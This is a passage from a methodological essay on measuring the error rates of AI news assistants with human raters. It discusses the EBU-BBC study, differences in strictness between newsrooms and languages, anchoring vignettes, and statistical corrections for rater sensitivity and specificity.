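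For factual claims, Kahneman and his co-authors have the better case. Sweden either was or wasn't a member of NATO on the day of the answer, and readers couldn't learn which from a report that half of raters thought it was. The team should look for the evidence that settles the question but keep the original labels, because a split among raters is a good sign that a claim needs another check.

Raters judging a claim about what "most countries" say may agree on every fact but disagree about what "most" means. Until the team defines the word, their disagreement shows that the codebook is incomplete, which is the kind of information Aroyo and Welty had in mind. The codebook can fix this by, for example, defining "most" as more than half and requiring the source to support a count, after which any disagreement about such a claim is noise.

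Severity judgments are the hardest to classify because the disagreement can be noise or a real difference in values. It is noise when a rater calls the same wrong date minor on Monday and significant on Thursday, and there is no reason to preserve it. But experts can also differ consistently about how much harm an error does and who would suffer it, and more evidence about the claim won't resolve that. A headline figure needs one threshold, so the team has to pick one and train its raters to apply it. The team should say that the threshold is a choice and also publish the rate under a stricter and a more lenient one. Averaging the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries would have produced a standard that neither A nor C held and that nobody had chosen.

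When context is missing, the disagreement comes from the test question, and adding raters does little to fix it. Asking a hundred physicians would show how many want the model to ask about the child's weight, but the criterion would still be unclear. It is better to add the weight to the prompt. If the aim is to test how a model handles incomplete questions, the team can leave the weight out and write down what a good response should do about it. Either way, raters no longer have to invent the missing facts.

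Often a team won't know in advance whether raters disagree because someone slipped or because they hold different settled views. The most direct test is to give raters some of the same answers again a few weeks later, without their earlier labels. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, there is little reason to look for deeper differences in their views. If each repeats the same label and gives the same reason, the team has found a real difference that its codebook should address. Neither the HealthBench physicians nor the three psychiatrists graded anything twice, and *NewsBench* reports no such test. Repeating 50 answers would have added about a seventh to the psychiatrists' original rating work and shown whether their disagreement was as principled as it sounded in the interviews.

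## Raters in different institutions and languages

When a panel spans several institutions, raters at one institution can be stricter overall than those at another, in addition to differing individually. This may have contributed to the wide range of results in the EBU-BBC study. Across its 23 sets of graded answers, the share with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with a significant accuracy issue ranged from 8% to 40%.

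Some variation is inevitable with sets this small. The average set had 2,709 / 23, or about 118, answers. If every set had the same underlying rate of 45%, the standard error of a set's observed rate would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{118}} \approx 0.046$$

About 95% of sets should then fall between 36% and 54%, within 1.96 standard errors of 45%. With 23 sets, perhaps one would fall outside that range, and probably not by much. But the lowest set is four standard errors below the average, and the highest is almost five above it. The same calculation for other criteria gives similar results.

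| Significant issues | All sets | Range expected from sampling error | Lowest set | Highest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45% | 36–54% | 26% | 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 23–39% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 13–27% | 8% | 40% |
| Context | 14% | 8–20% | 4% | 24% |
| Opinion and fact | 6% | 2–10% | 1% | 17% |

If anything, the calculation overestimates how much the sets would differ by chance, because they all used the same 30 questions and the same four assistants, making them more alike than random samples would be.

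The two extremes also give a rough idea of how much variation is left to explain. The highest and lowest of 23 normally distributed values are typically about 3.9 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 41 points suggests a standard deviation of about 11 points. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. Subtracting its variance from the total leaves about four fifths of the variance, or a standard deviation of about 10 points, for real differences between the sets.

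Differences in individual journalists' strictness are unlikely to explain much of this spread. A newsroom had about 12 raters on average, so strict and lenient ones would partly cancel out. To move newsroom averages by 10 points, individual journalists' rates would need a standard deviation of about 10 × √12, or 35 points, which would mean many of them flagged nearly everything or nearly nothing. A newsroom that relied on two or three people could still have ended up with mostly strict or mostly lenient raters by chance. But most of the spread probably comes from something a whole newsroom shared, either its standards or the answers it received.

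### Worse answers or stricter newsrooms

The rate that newsroom *b* reports has three parts:

$$p_b = q_b + s_b + e_b$$

Here *q* is the rate that the newsroom's answers would have received under a common standard, *s* is the amount that the newsroom's own strictness adds or subtracts, and *e* is sampling error. Each broadcaster graded only its own answers, in its own language, so the study has 23 observed rates for estimating 23 values of *q* and 23 of *s*. A set with a 67% rate could contain the worst answers or come from the strictest journalists, and it is impossible to determine which from these labels.

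The EBU warns that the research "was not designed to provide comparisons between countries or languages" and lists several possible reasons for the spread. Assistants may be weaker in languages with less training data, they may find fewer sources, and some broadcasters' websites may be harder for them to read. The EBU adds that newsrooms probably also interpreted the rating scale differently, despite its efforts to prevent this. The quality checks could correct only part of that problem. Project teams reviewed the ratings that journalists had marked as significant, so they could catch overly strict labels but would normally have missed a serious error marked as "some issues".

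The assistants left out links more often in other languages than in English. This is one piece of evidence that the answers themselves differed by language, because a computer can check for links without relying on a rater's judgment. The EBU counted a missing link as a significant sourcing issue, so this difference raised the rates in other languages however strict the journalists were. It can't explain the range in accuracy.

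Another of the EBU's examples is less convincing. Asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that he was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that the main target was the European Union. The EBU suggests that the language or location of a question may influence the answer's claims. That may well be true, but the difference here could also come from comparing two different assistants, or from the prompts, which told each assistant to prefer the broadcaster's own reporting. That reporting would naturally emphasise the effects at home.

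Comparing sets in the same language would have been more informative. Fourteen of the 23 sets share a language with at least one other: four are in English, three each in German and French, and two each in Dutch and Swedish. If the three German sets had differed almost as much as the whole panel, language could hardly have been the main cause. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the EBU published the lowest and highest rates but not the rate for each set.

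### The broadcasters' stake

In the report that presents the error rates, the broadcasters also make demands of AI companies and governments. They want more control over whether and how assistants use their content, prominent links to the original articles, and attention from regulators to how easily people can find public service news. A high error rate strengthens the case for these demands.

Some of the errors also harm the broadcasters directly. When the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked Gemini whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, the answer listed SVT among his critics. SVT called this "deeply troubling". The answer also misleads readers, but a broadcaster has a particular reason to find it serious if it has a duty to be impartial.

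Other projects that rely on experts try to avoid raters with a stake in the results. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is a University of Gothenburg project in which experts rate political institutions around the world. It disqualifies people with close ties to political parties or senior officials. When it can't find impartial experts, it looks for a group with differing views. The EBU's panel had neither safeguard, because all its raters worked for organisations with much the same interest.

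There is still a good case for using journalists as raters. A newsroom knows what it published and whom it quoted, so it can recognise mistakes that an outsider would miss. Radio France, for example, saw at once that Gemini had used material from a satirical radio segment to answer a question about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute. The journalists had to describe every significant issue in writing, which makes their judgments easier to challenge. The criteria didn't penalise assistants for using other publishers' articles. The EBU also reported that the BBC's rate of significant issues had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%, an improvement that wouldn't help a campaign against the AI companies.

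All the broadcasters shared the stake, so it is more likely to have raised the overall 45% than to have caused the gap between 26% and 67%. The best remedy is probably to keep the journalists as graders and have some people without a stake, such as independent fact-checkers, grade part of the same material.

### Grading the same answers

At least two newsrooms have to grade the same answers to tell whether a high flag rate comes from strict grading or bad answers. Suppose newsroom A flags 30% of the answers in its set and newsroom B flags 60% in its set. They then swap sets and grade the answers without seeing each other's labels.

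| | Graded by A | Graded by B |
|---|---|---|
| A's answers | 30% | 45% |
| B's answers | 45% | 60% |

B flags 15 percentage points more answers than A in both sets, so B is stricter. Both newsrooms flag 15 points more of B's answers than of A's, so B's answers are also worse. Each difference accounts for half of the original gap. If B had flagged 60% of both sets and A 30% of both, strictness would have explained the whole gap.

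An exchange can also show whether newsrooms treat their own answers differently. If both flagged more of their own answers than the other newsroom did, their stake may have influenced them, or they may equally have known their own coverage better and found more real errors. The team would have to read the written reasons to find out which.

The overlap set, the answers that both newsrooms grade, doesn't need to be huge, but a few dozen answers give only a rough estimate. Suppose that, of 100 shared answers, B flags 20 that A passes and A flags 5 that B passes. B's flag rate is then 15 points higher than A's, with a confidence interval of about 6 to 24 points. With 50 answers in the same proportions, the interval would be about 2 to 28 points.

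For a panel as large as the EBU's, having every group grade a common set of answers is simpler than arranging hundreds of exchanges between pairs of groups. If all 23 groups of raters had graded the same 30 answers, this would have added 690 gradings, a quarter of the original total, or two or three more answers per journalist. Thirty answers would be too few to correct any one newsroom's rate precisely, but they would probably show whether differences in strictness explained most of the spread between newsrooms or only a little of it.

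Newsrooms that don't share a language can grade the same answers only if someone translates them or some raters know both languages. A translator may tidy up a confusing sentence or make a quote look altered when it wasn't, and the links still lead to articles that raters who rely on the translation can't read.

Bilingual raters avoid this by grading answers in both languages. The EBU's panel could have looked for them at Yle, which works in Finnish and Swedish, at CBC and Radio-Canada, which belong to the same organisation, or in Belgium, which has a broadcaster in each of its main languages. Bilingual staff at Yle could have linked the Finnish answers to the Swedish ones, and an exchange between Yle and SVT would have added a second Swedish newsroom. Each added link makes the comparison less precise. If each link's estimate of the difference in strictness has a standard error of 5 points,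 the standard error after three independent links is 5 × √3, or almost 9. Bilingual raters may also be more forgiving in their second language because they miss some nuances.

Another option is to write the common answers and plant errors in them. The team might prepare 20 answers about well-known events, put a serious error in eight of them and a trivial one in another six, and have professionals translate them all into every language. Because the team knows where the errors are, it can measure how many each newsroom finds and how severely the newsroom judges them. The translators need to preserve each error and the clues that reveal it. The topics also have to matter about equally everywhere, because a mistake about a British police force may seem serious in Manchester and trivial in Tbilisi.

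### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they ask people in different places to describe themselves. In 2002 the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that Kerala, the Indian state with the highest life expectancy, also had the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had poor medical facilities and low life expectancy, but its people reported very little illness. It is more plausible that people in the two states had different ideas of what counts as being ill than that people in Bihar were healthier.

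*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed a way to measure such differences. Respondents rate themselves, for example on their health, and then use the same scale to rate a few invented people from short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if one group rates the invented people as healthier than another group does, the two groups are using the scale differently. Researchers can then adjust the self-ratings for this difference.

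A vignette for journalists could read: "A reader asks whether anyone is in custody over a museum theft. The assistant answers that police are holding two men. In fact, the police had released one of them the previous evening." The journalist rates the answer as having "no issues", "some issues" or "significant issues". This takes a minute or two because there is nothing to look up. A short text with an invented setting is also fairly easy to translate.

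The vignette gives the journalist both the claim and the truth, so it measures only the severity threshold. An answer with a planted error also tests whether the journalist finds the mistake. If two newsrooms rate vignettes alike but one finds far fewer planted errors, the low error rate it reports for the AI probably reflects less thorough checking. Planted errors resemble what *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, calls an external anchor. An example is public records that show whether people who say they voted did so.

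Vignettes work only if raters understand them in the same way and judge them as they judge real answers. The second condition may be hard to meet in a newsroom, because a journalist may be much stricter when an assistant attributes a false claim to their own employer than when it makes an error about an invented theft. Some of the vignettes should therefore describe an assistant misquoting "your organisation".

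### How V-Dem models different thresholds

V-Dem uses vignettes in a statistical model that gives each rater their own thresholds between the levels of a scale. About five experts rate each country on each question for each year, and most of them rate only one country. One question asks how far a country's authorities respect freedom from political killings, on a five-level scale from "not respected" to "fully respected". For the same situation, an expert in one country may choose "mostly respected" and an expert in another "somewhat respected".

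In the model, described by Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, every case has a true position on a continuous scale. Experts perceive it with some error and then choose a level according to where their own thresholds lie. The same idea applies to AI answers. Let *z*ₐ be the seriousness of the faults in answer *a*, and let *τ*ᵣ be the point at which rater *r* starts calling faults significant. If the rater's errors of perception follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*ᵣ, then

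$$P(\text{rater } r \text{ flags answer } a) = \Phi\left(\frac{z_a - \tau_r}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, positive numbers into higher probabilities and negative numbers into lower ones. A lenient rater has a high *τ*ᵣ, and an erratic rater has a high *σ*ᵣ, which reduces the weight of that rater's labels in the model.

A scale with more than two levels needs several thresholds per rater. The probability that the rater chooses level *k* is the probability that the perceived seriousness falls between the threshold below that level and the one above it:

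$$P(y_{ar} = k) = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k} - z_a}{\sigma_r}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k-1} - z_a}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

In a small example of how common answers help, two newsrooms each grade their own answers and the same set of anchor answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each newsroom as a single rater with *σ* = 1 and assume that all the answers in a set are equally serious.

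| | Newsroom A | Newsroom B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among its own answers | 31% | 62% |
| *z* − *τ* for its own answers | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Flags among the anchor answers | 42% | 62% |
| *z* − *τ* for the anchor answers | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The newsrooms' own answers determine only *z* − *τ*, because adding the same amount to *z* and *τ* doesn't change any probability. Newsroom B's higher figure could therefore mean that its answers are worse or that its threshold is lower, which is the same problem the EBU had. The anchor answers have the same *z* for both newsrooms, so the difference on those answers, 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5, must come from the newsrooms' thresholds. By B's standard, A's own answers would have a *z* − *τ* of −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and B would have flagged 50% of them. The gap between the two newsrooms' sets of answers would then fall from 31 points to 12.

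The anchor answers need to be borderline, because a fault so serious that both newsrooms nearly always flag it is little help in locating their thresholds. V-Dem therefore writes its vignettes close to the boundaries between levels. After each round it looks for vignettes that experts ranked inconsistently, and in 2018 it replaced roughly the worst-performing fifth of them.

V-Dem also has 600 to 700 "bridge coders", experts who rate at least one additional country over a long period. Bilingual journalists would play the same role in a news study. Another 350 experts rated several countries for a single year, usually 2012. These extra ratings caused sudden jumps in some countries' scores, so V-Dem now uses them only to estimate the experts' thresholds and reliability.

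Even so, many experts have few links to colleagues elsewhere. To compensate, the model assumes that experts in the same country have similar thresholds, and that countries' average thresholds lie fairly close to a world average. Pemstein and colleagues chose the figure for this closeness after a good deal of experimentation and describe it as "somewhat arbitrary".

They also had to choose a starting point for each country's score. When they started every country in the middle of the scale, northern European countries with perfect ratings sometimes drifted towards the middle because they lacked links to other countries. The Netherlands' estimate on political killings got worse in 2013 and 2014, the only period in which all its raters agreed there were none. V-Dem now starts from the average of the experts' own ratings and lets the model move away from it where the links support this. Pemstein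 and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves differences in thresholds uncorrected where links are scarce.

The newsrooms in the EBU's data graded no answers in common, so such a model wouldn't help. If it started from each newsroom's own rate, it would largely return that rate. If it started from the overall average, it would pull the newsrooms' rates towards 45%. Either way, its estimate of how much of the spread came from strictness would reflect the starting assumption.

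V-Dem has looked for personal characteristics that predict how experts rate. The only consistent predictor was country of origin, and domestic experts judged more harshly. Their harsher ratings may be justified, because people who live in a country may know more about what goes wrong there. But the difference suggests that being close to the subject can affect ratings even when a project has screened its experts for impartiality.

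### Training in English and grading in another language

Raters who share a codebook may still apply it differently when they work in a language other than the one in which they learned it. Content analysts have long treated this as a separate problem, and Jochen Peter and Edmund Lauf wrote about it in *Reliability in cross-national content analysis* (2003). Projects that span several countries can train everyone in English, have them label the same English texts and calculate their agreement. This is an easy way to create a common set, but it doesn't test how well raters agree when they label texts in other languages, which is what most of them will be doing.

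A Lithuanian journalist may agree fully with colleagues about English examples but apply a different threshold to Lithuanian answers, where odd phrases and misleading hints are easier for them to notice. Another may do badly in the test because of weak English but grade Lithuanian answers well. Raters also have to translate terms such as "materially mislead" into their own language. V-Dem, most of whose experts aren't native English speakers, lists linguistic misunderstandings among its sources of error. It also offers its questionnaire in French, Spanish and Russian, but 81% of its experts use the English version.

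EITM's *Inter-Coder Reliability* describes a test in the working languages instead. Before the main work began, coders labelled 150 items as relevant or irrelevant in the languages they would code, and the project compared each coder's labels with the majority's. This shows whether a coder can do the real task. However, comparing German coders with their own majority can't show whether Germans as a group are stricter than Finns. A news study needs a test in each working language to check the raters within it, and a test on common material to compare raters across languages.

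Even a perfect translation of the codebook may not make the labels comparable. *Grounding the Comparative Turn in Communications*, a guide to the computer analysis of texts in several languages, distinguishes what words literally mean from how people understand them locally. The word "socialism" may recall an authoritarian past in parts of Eastern Europe, while American conservatives often use it as an insult for progressive policies. If an assistant wrongly calls a politician a socialist, journalists in Prague and Washington may grade the error differently and both be right, because their readers would draw different conclusions.

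That difference is real, so a statistical model shouldn't remove it as if it were a difference in strictness. The codebook has to specify which reader the rater should imagine. A domestic reader is the natural choice if each broadcaster wants to know how well assistants serve its own audience. A comparison of languages works better if all raters imagine the same reader, such as an adult who follows international news but has no connection to the story.

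Researchers often neglect these checks. The guide draws on a review of 854 quantitative text studies published between 2016 and 2020. Only about 45% of them justified treating their texts as comparable across languages and cases. The review included computational studies, so the figure doesn't measure how often researchers leave human raters untested.

### Ten languages and one annotation guide

Government AI institutes faced many of these difficulties in a joint test of two language models. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and France graded responses in ten languages. They were testing safety, not accuracy, so the raters judged whether a response was acceptable and whether the model had refused the request. The grading procedure is still a useful comparison for the EBU's.

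Singapore's institute led the exercise, ran the tests, and sent the other institutes the responses, a shared annotation guide and a tool for calculating the results. Each institute graded responses in one to three languages. Canada's, for example, took Cantonese and Farsi, and France's took French. An AI grader had already labelled every response, and the human raters recorded their own labels and explained any disagreement. Their spreadsheet contained the AI grader's label and reasoning, which may have made some raters more likely to agree with it.

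During the work, the institutes discussed difficult cases and added a label, "N.A.", for responses that fitted neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" because they were gibberish, off topic or in the wrong language. In the Cantonese test, one model answered half the prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. Vij and colleagues recommend more labels of this kind, so that a safety score doesn't depend on how each rater handles a meaningless response.

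Most languages had very few raters. One person made all the observations about Farsi, and the Cantonese section also refers to a single annotator. The institutes made spot checks but published no agreement coefficient for human raters. Raters sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

Raters seem to have understood the shared guide differently on one of the most common difficulties, a response that starts with a warning and then helps anyway. One response in the Cantonese test warned against making fake videos of a public figure but explained how to do it. The annotator passed it because the guide seemed to require that, but doubted that the guide was right. In another example, a human rater failed a response about testing a named person's hair for DNA because its detail seemed to encourage the user "in spite of some warnings". The cases differ, so both labels may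 be defensible.

Vij and colleagues report how often the AI grader's labels differed from the human ones.

| Language | Labels on which the AI grader and humans differed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less each |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Each language had its own human raters, so Japanese may have had the highest disagreement because the raters in Japan were stricter, not because the AI grader was worst at Japanese. The prompts also differed between languages. Attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that included them, and the Cantonese and Farsi tests left them out. The 8.3% figure for French may mostly describe refusals. According to France's own section, humans and the AI grader agreed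 on acceptability 97% of the time and differed on refusals in 8% of cases in two of the datasets.

The exercise included a check on whether labels differed because of the responses or because of the raters. When a response in another language received a different label from its English counterpart, raters considered why. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of these mismatches to real differences in content. That is encouraging, but raters are poorly placed to notice their own strictness. The check also covered only labels that differed, so it would have missed cases where a lenient rater gave a worse response the same label as its counterpart.

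A better check would have been for each institute to label the same 50 English responses independently, since raters in several languages already compared their responses with the English ones. A rater's threshold in English may not carry over fully to Telugu or Korean. But if Japan's raters had marked far more of those 50 responses as failures than France's, readers would have had reason to doubt that the AI grader was the main cause of the 18.9%.

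## From individual labels to a published error rate

After the raters finish, the team combines their labels into one final label per answer and calculates the error rate from those. Raters miss some real errors and flag some error-free answers, and both mistakes can distort the rate. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that raters flag, and specificity is the share of error-free answers that they leave unflagged.

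Suppose a panel's raters have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, meaning they catch four out of five significant errors and wrongly flag one sound answer in twenty. An error is significant here if the codebook, correctly applied, would count it as significant.

### One label per answer

The cheapest method is to have one rater grade each answer and treat that label as final. This assumes that raters' mistakes are rare or cancel out, and it leaves no record of disagreement.

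In double rating with adjudication, two raters grade each answer independently and a third person decides when they disagree, as senior experts did for *NewsBench*. If a fifth of the answers contain real errors, two of these raters would disagree on 32% of those answers and 9.5% of the others, or 14% overall. Each answer would take 2.14 gradings on average, including adjudication.

A team can also have three raters grade everything and take the majority label. If the adjudicator is no better than the other raters and doesn't look at their labels, this gives the same final labels as adjudication, because a third vote matters only when the first two differ. Grading everything three times is still useful for measuring agreement.

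| Method | Gradings per answer | Real errors caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1 | 80% | 5% |
| Two raters, adjudicator as good as a rater | 2.14 | 90% | 0.7% |
| Two raters, adjudicator always right | 2.14 | 96% | 0.25% |
| Majority of three raters | 3 | 90% | 0.7% |

Even a perfect adjudicator catches only 96% of the errors, because answers that both raters passed never reach adjudication. The table also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If all three rely on the same outdated article, as in the NATO example, extra raters help much less than the table suggests.

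Once two raters agree on perhaps 70% or 80% of a test sample, the team usually settles the remaining disagreements somehow and ignores them in the analysis. *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* (Grimmer, King and Superti, 2015) criticises this practice and proves that the average accuracy of two raters can't exceed (1 + agreement) / 2. Raters who agree on 84% of answers are therefore right about at most 92% on average. Agreement sets no minimum on accuracy, because the raters may share their mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of documents belong to a category, and two raters classify 80% and 90% of documents correctly. Averaging their estimates of the category's share gives 64%, and classifying more documents wouldn't bring that figure any closer to 70%.

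### Estimating each rater's accuracy

Majority vote gives every rater the same weight, which makes sense only if they are equally reliable, as *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) points out. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's accuracy from the labels, without an answer key.

1. Take the majority label of each answer as a provisional truth.
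2. Calculate each rater's sensitivity and specificity against the provisional labels, and the overall error rate *q*.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability that each answer contains an error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each answer in proportion to its probability, until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, the odds that an answer contains an error start at *q* / (1 − *q*). Each rater who flags the answer multiplies the odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and each rater who passes it multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

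Suppose *q* is 20% and one rater out of three flags an answer. If all three have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the answer has a 15% probability of being wrong, so the method agrees with the majority. That probability rises to 85% if the rater who flagged it has a sensitivity of 0.90, the other two have a sensitivity of 0.50, and all three have a specificity of 0.99. The other two raters' passes are weak evidence that the answer is correct because each of them misses half of all errors.

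With simulated raters, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid-Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points when no rater was adversarial, and 8.7 to 10.8 points when raters mostly missed positives. Missed positives seem likely in expert grading too, since a tired journalist will more easily overlook an error than invent one. But real panels may benefit less, because the simulation met the method's assumptions that each item has one true label and that raters make their mistakes independently.

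Dawid-Skene assumes that each item has one true label, which causes trouble when raters disagree about values. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. According to the fitted model, raters recognised a "truly" safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time. This is probably because many of them had a different idea of safety, which the model could only treat as error, and not because they were nearly guessing. Dawid-Skene therefore suits factual claims better than judgments of severity.

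Another assumption of the Dawid-Skene model is that a rater has the same chance of catching every real error. An extension called GLAD drops this assumption by giving each item its own difficulty. In GLAD, the chance of a correct label is 1 / (1 + e^(−*ab*)), where *a* is the rater's ability and *b* is how easy the item is (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026). *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a rival method for combining AI graders, examines the case where quality varies continuously and the classes are only a convenience. The Dawid-Skene model is then wrong, and adding more items can't reduce its error below a certain level.

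The method also needs many labels per rater. It needs at least three raters or some answers with known labels, because two raters giving yes-or-no labels provide only three independent proportions for estimating five unknowns. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set of sounds and videos, used known labels. Its team fixed the labels of a trusted subset, which had five independent annotations per item, and used each annotator's record on that subset to set their initial error rates. The in-house experts had no such record, so the team set the model to start by treating them as reliable. That may have been reasonable, but it assumes what a study of expert reliability is meant to measure.

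Each of the EBU's journalists graded perhaps two core answers with a significant accuracy issue, which is too few to estimate that journalist's sensitivity. For a panel like that, adjudicating a sample is more realistic than fitting a Dawid-Skene model.

### The rate that raters report

Flagged answers are of two kinds. If *q* is the true error rate, the raters correctly flag a share *q* × sensitivity of all answers. They also wrongly flag a share (1 − *q*) × (1 − specificity). The observed rate *p* is the sum:

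$$p = q \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-q)(1-\text{specificity})$$

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, three different true rates produce the following results.

| True rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 36% | 2.75% | 38.75% | 7% |
| 20% | 16% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| 6% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 9.5% | 49% |

The observed error rate is too low for the worst model and too high for the best one. When the true rate is 20%, the observed rate matches it only because the number of errors the raters missed equals the number of correct answers they flagged as errors. A fifth of the flags are still wrong, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from the flagged answers.

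False alarms distort the observed error rate more as models improve, because raters have fewer real errors to miss and more sound answers to flag by mistake. If a model's true error rate falls from 6% to 3%, the observed rate falls only from 9.5% to 7.25%, so the panel reports an improvement of about a quarter when errors have actually halved. A model that made no errors would still have an observed rate of 5%.

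When an error is rare, specificity is therefore the first thing to improve. The communication researcher Marko Bachl explains this in a talk about measuring rare content in political texts (*Seltene Inhalte, schwierige Messung*, 2025). A classifier for populist language had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of about 0.98. If 3% of texts were populist, it would label 4.2% as populist. Raising its sensitivity to 0.90 would worsen the estimate to 4.8%, because the missed texts currently offset some of the false alarms. Raising its specificity to 0.99 instead would lower the estimate to 3.1%.

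### The EBU's quality check

The EBU's project teams reviewed the significant ratings by checking that the evidence was clear and the classification correct, comparing similar cases, and consulting the original journalist or the central team where necessary. The central team then checked the data again. The report does not describe an equivalent review of the answers that journalists had marked as free of issues.

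Even a perfect check of this kind removes only false alarms, so the panel in the table would be left with just its correct flags. It would report a true error rate of 45% as 36%, and one of 20% as 16%. The EBU's check may therefore have made some of its rates too low, even though the broadcasters had an interest in high rates.

There are exceptions. Comparing similar cases may have led some teams to give a harsher label to an answer that a journalist had marked too leniently. Teams also checked that journalists had logged sourcing issues correctly, and that check could easily add issues as well as remove them, because anyone can see whether an answer has a link. The reviewers worked for the same newsrooms as the journalists and may have shared the journalists' idea of what counts as significant, so their approval of a label doesn't show that another newsroom would have kept it.

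Doctors have a similar problem when they order a confirmatory test only for people who first test positive, which Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes as the usual practice. They learn how many positives were false but not how many sick people tested negative.

The EBU could have estimated its missed errors from a fairly small sample. Journalists found no significant issue with general accuracy in 2,204 answers. Suppose a second team had regraded 200 of these at random and found significant errors in 10, or 5%. That would suggest about 110 missed errors on top of the 464 recorded, and the rate of significant inaccuracy would rise from 17% to 21%. The estimate would be rough, since that result is compatible with anything from about 60 to 200 missed errors, but readers would still learn far more from it than from another check of the flagged answers.

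### Correcting the rate

If a team knows its raters' sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$q = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease. The corrected rate for the observed 9.5% is (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 6%. The formula fails if raters flag good and bad answers at the same rate, because the denominator is then zero and the labels can't be used to estimate the true rate.

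In a 2017 paper, Bachl and Michael Scharkow argued that content analysts should make this kind of correction. Researchers routinely report how well their raters agreed, but they rarely consider how the remaining mistakes affect their results. In the paper's simulations, correction often removed much of the bias if the team had collected suitable information about its raters' mistakes. Bachl and Scharkow also addressed the objection that nobody knows the true labels. They defined the "true" label as the one that the people who wrote the codebook would give. Those people already decide such cases when they train raters, so they can label a set of test answers and measure every rater against those labels. This corrects only for raters' departures from the codebook, so a badly chosen severity threshold would still affect the result.

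The correction also increases the uncertainty. Suppose raters flag 20% of 1,000 answers, and the team estimates their sensitivity from 50 answers with real errors and their specificity from 200 without. An ordinary confidence interval runs from 17.5% to 22.5%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives a variance formula with extra terms for the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. With that formula, the interval runs from about 14.5% to 25.5%, which better reflects the real uncertainty. Grading many thousands more answers would still leave a margin of over four points either way, because it wouldn't improve the estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

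Edwards and colleagues give an example of how fragile the result can be. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are consistent with a true rate of zero. The estimate of specificity came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. Without that one false positive, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%. A team that expects few errors should therefore devote most of its validation effort to sound answers.

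The test answers also need to resemble those in the study. If the team chooses obvious errors, its raters will look more sensitive than they are. A negative corrected rate suggests a problem. For example, an observed rate of 4% with a specificity of 0.95 would give −1.3%, probably because the raters raised fewer false alarms in the main study than in the test.

A team without validation data can still calculate the rate under several plausible pairs of values. The lowest rate for confusing opinion with fact in any of the EBU's 23 sets was 1%. The false-alarm rate in that set, after the quality check, can hardly have been much higher than 1%, because false alarms alone would have produced a higher figure.

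### Six questions and one headline

Because a significant issue on any of six rating questions was enough to count an answer towards the 45%, a sound answer had six chances to fail. If the false-alarm rate is 2% on each question and the mistakes are independent, the share of perfect answers that end up with a flag is

$$1 - 0.98^6 \approx 0.11$$

In the EBU's study the figure would be closer to 10%, because only 39% of answers contained direct quotes and only 82% used or referred to the broadcaster's content. It would be even lower if false alarms were concentrated in the same answers, since six false alarms on one answer count the same as one. This may happen when a journalist dislikes an answer and marks it down on everything.

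Missed errors, by contrast, become less likely when the questions are combined. An answer with two real issues, each with an 80% chance of being caught, has a 96% chance of at least one flag. Combining the questions therefore tends to raise sensitivity and lower specificity, and both changes increase the published error rate.

The quality check must have limited this. If it removed three quarters of the false alarms, leaving 0.5% per question, only about 3% of perfect answers would still count as bad. So false alarms probably account for little of the 45%. They would matter much more in a future round with better assistants, where that 3% might be a large part of the total.

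### Comparing models

When the same raters grade two models and make the same kinds of mistake on both, the false alarms largely cancel out. Subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

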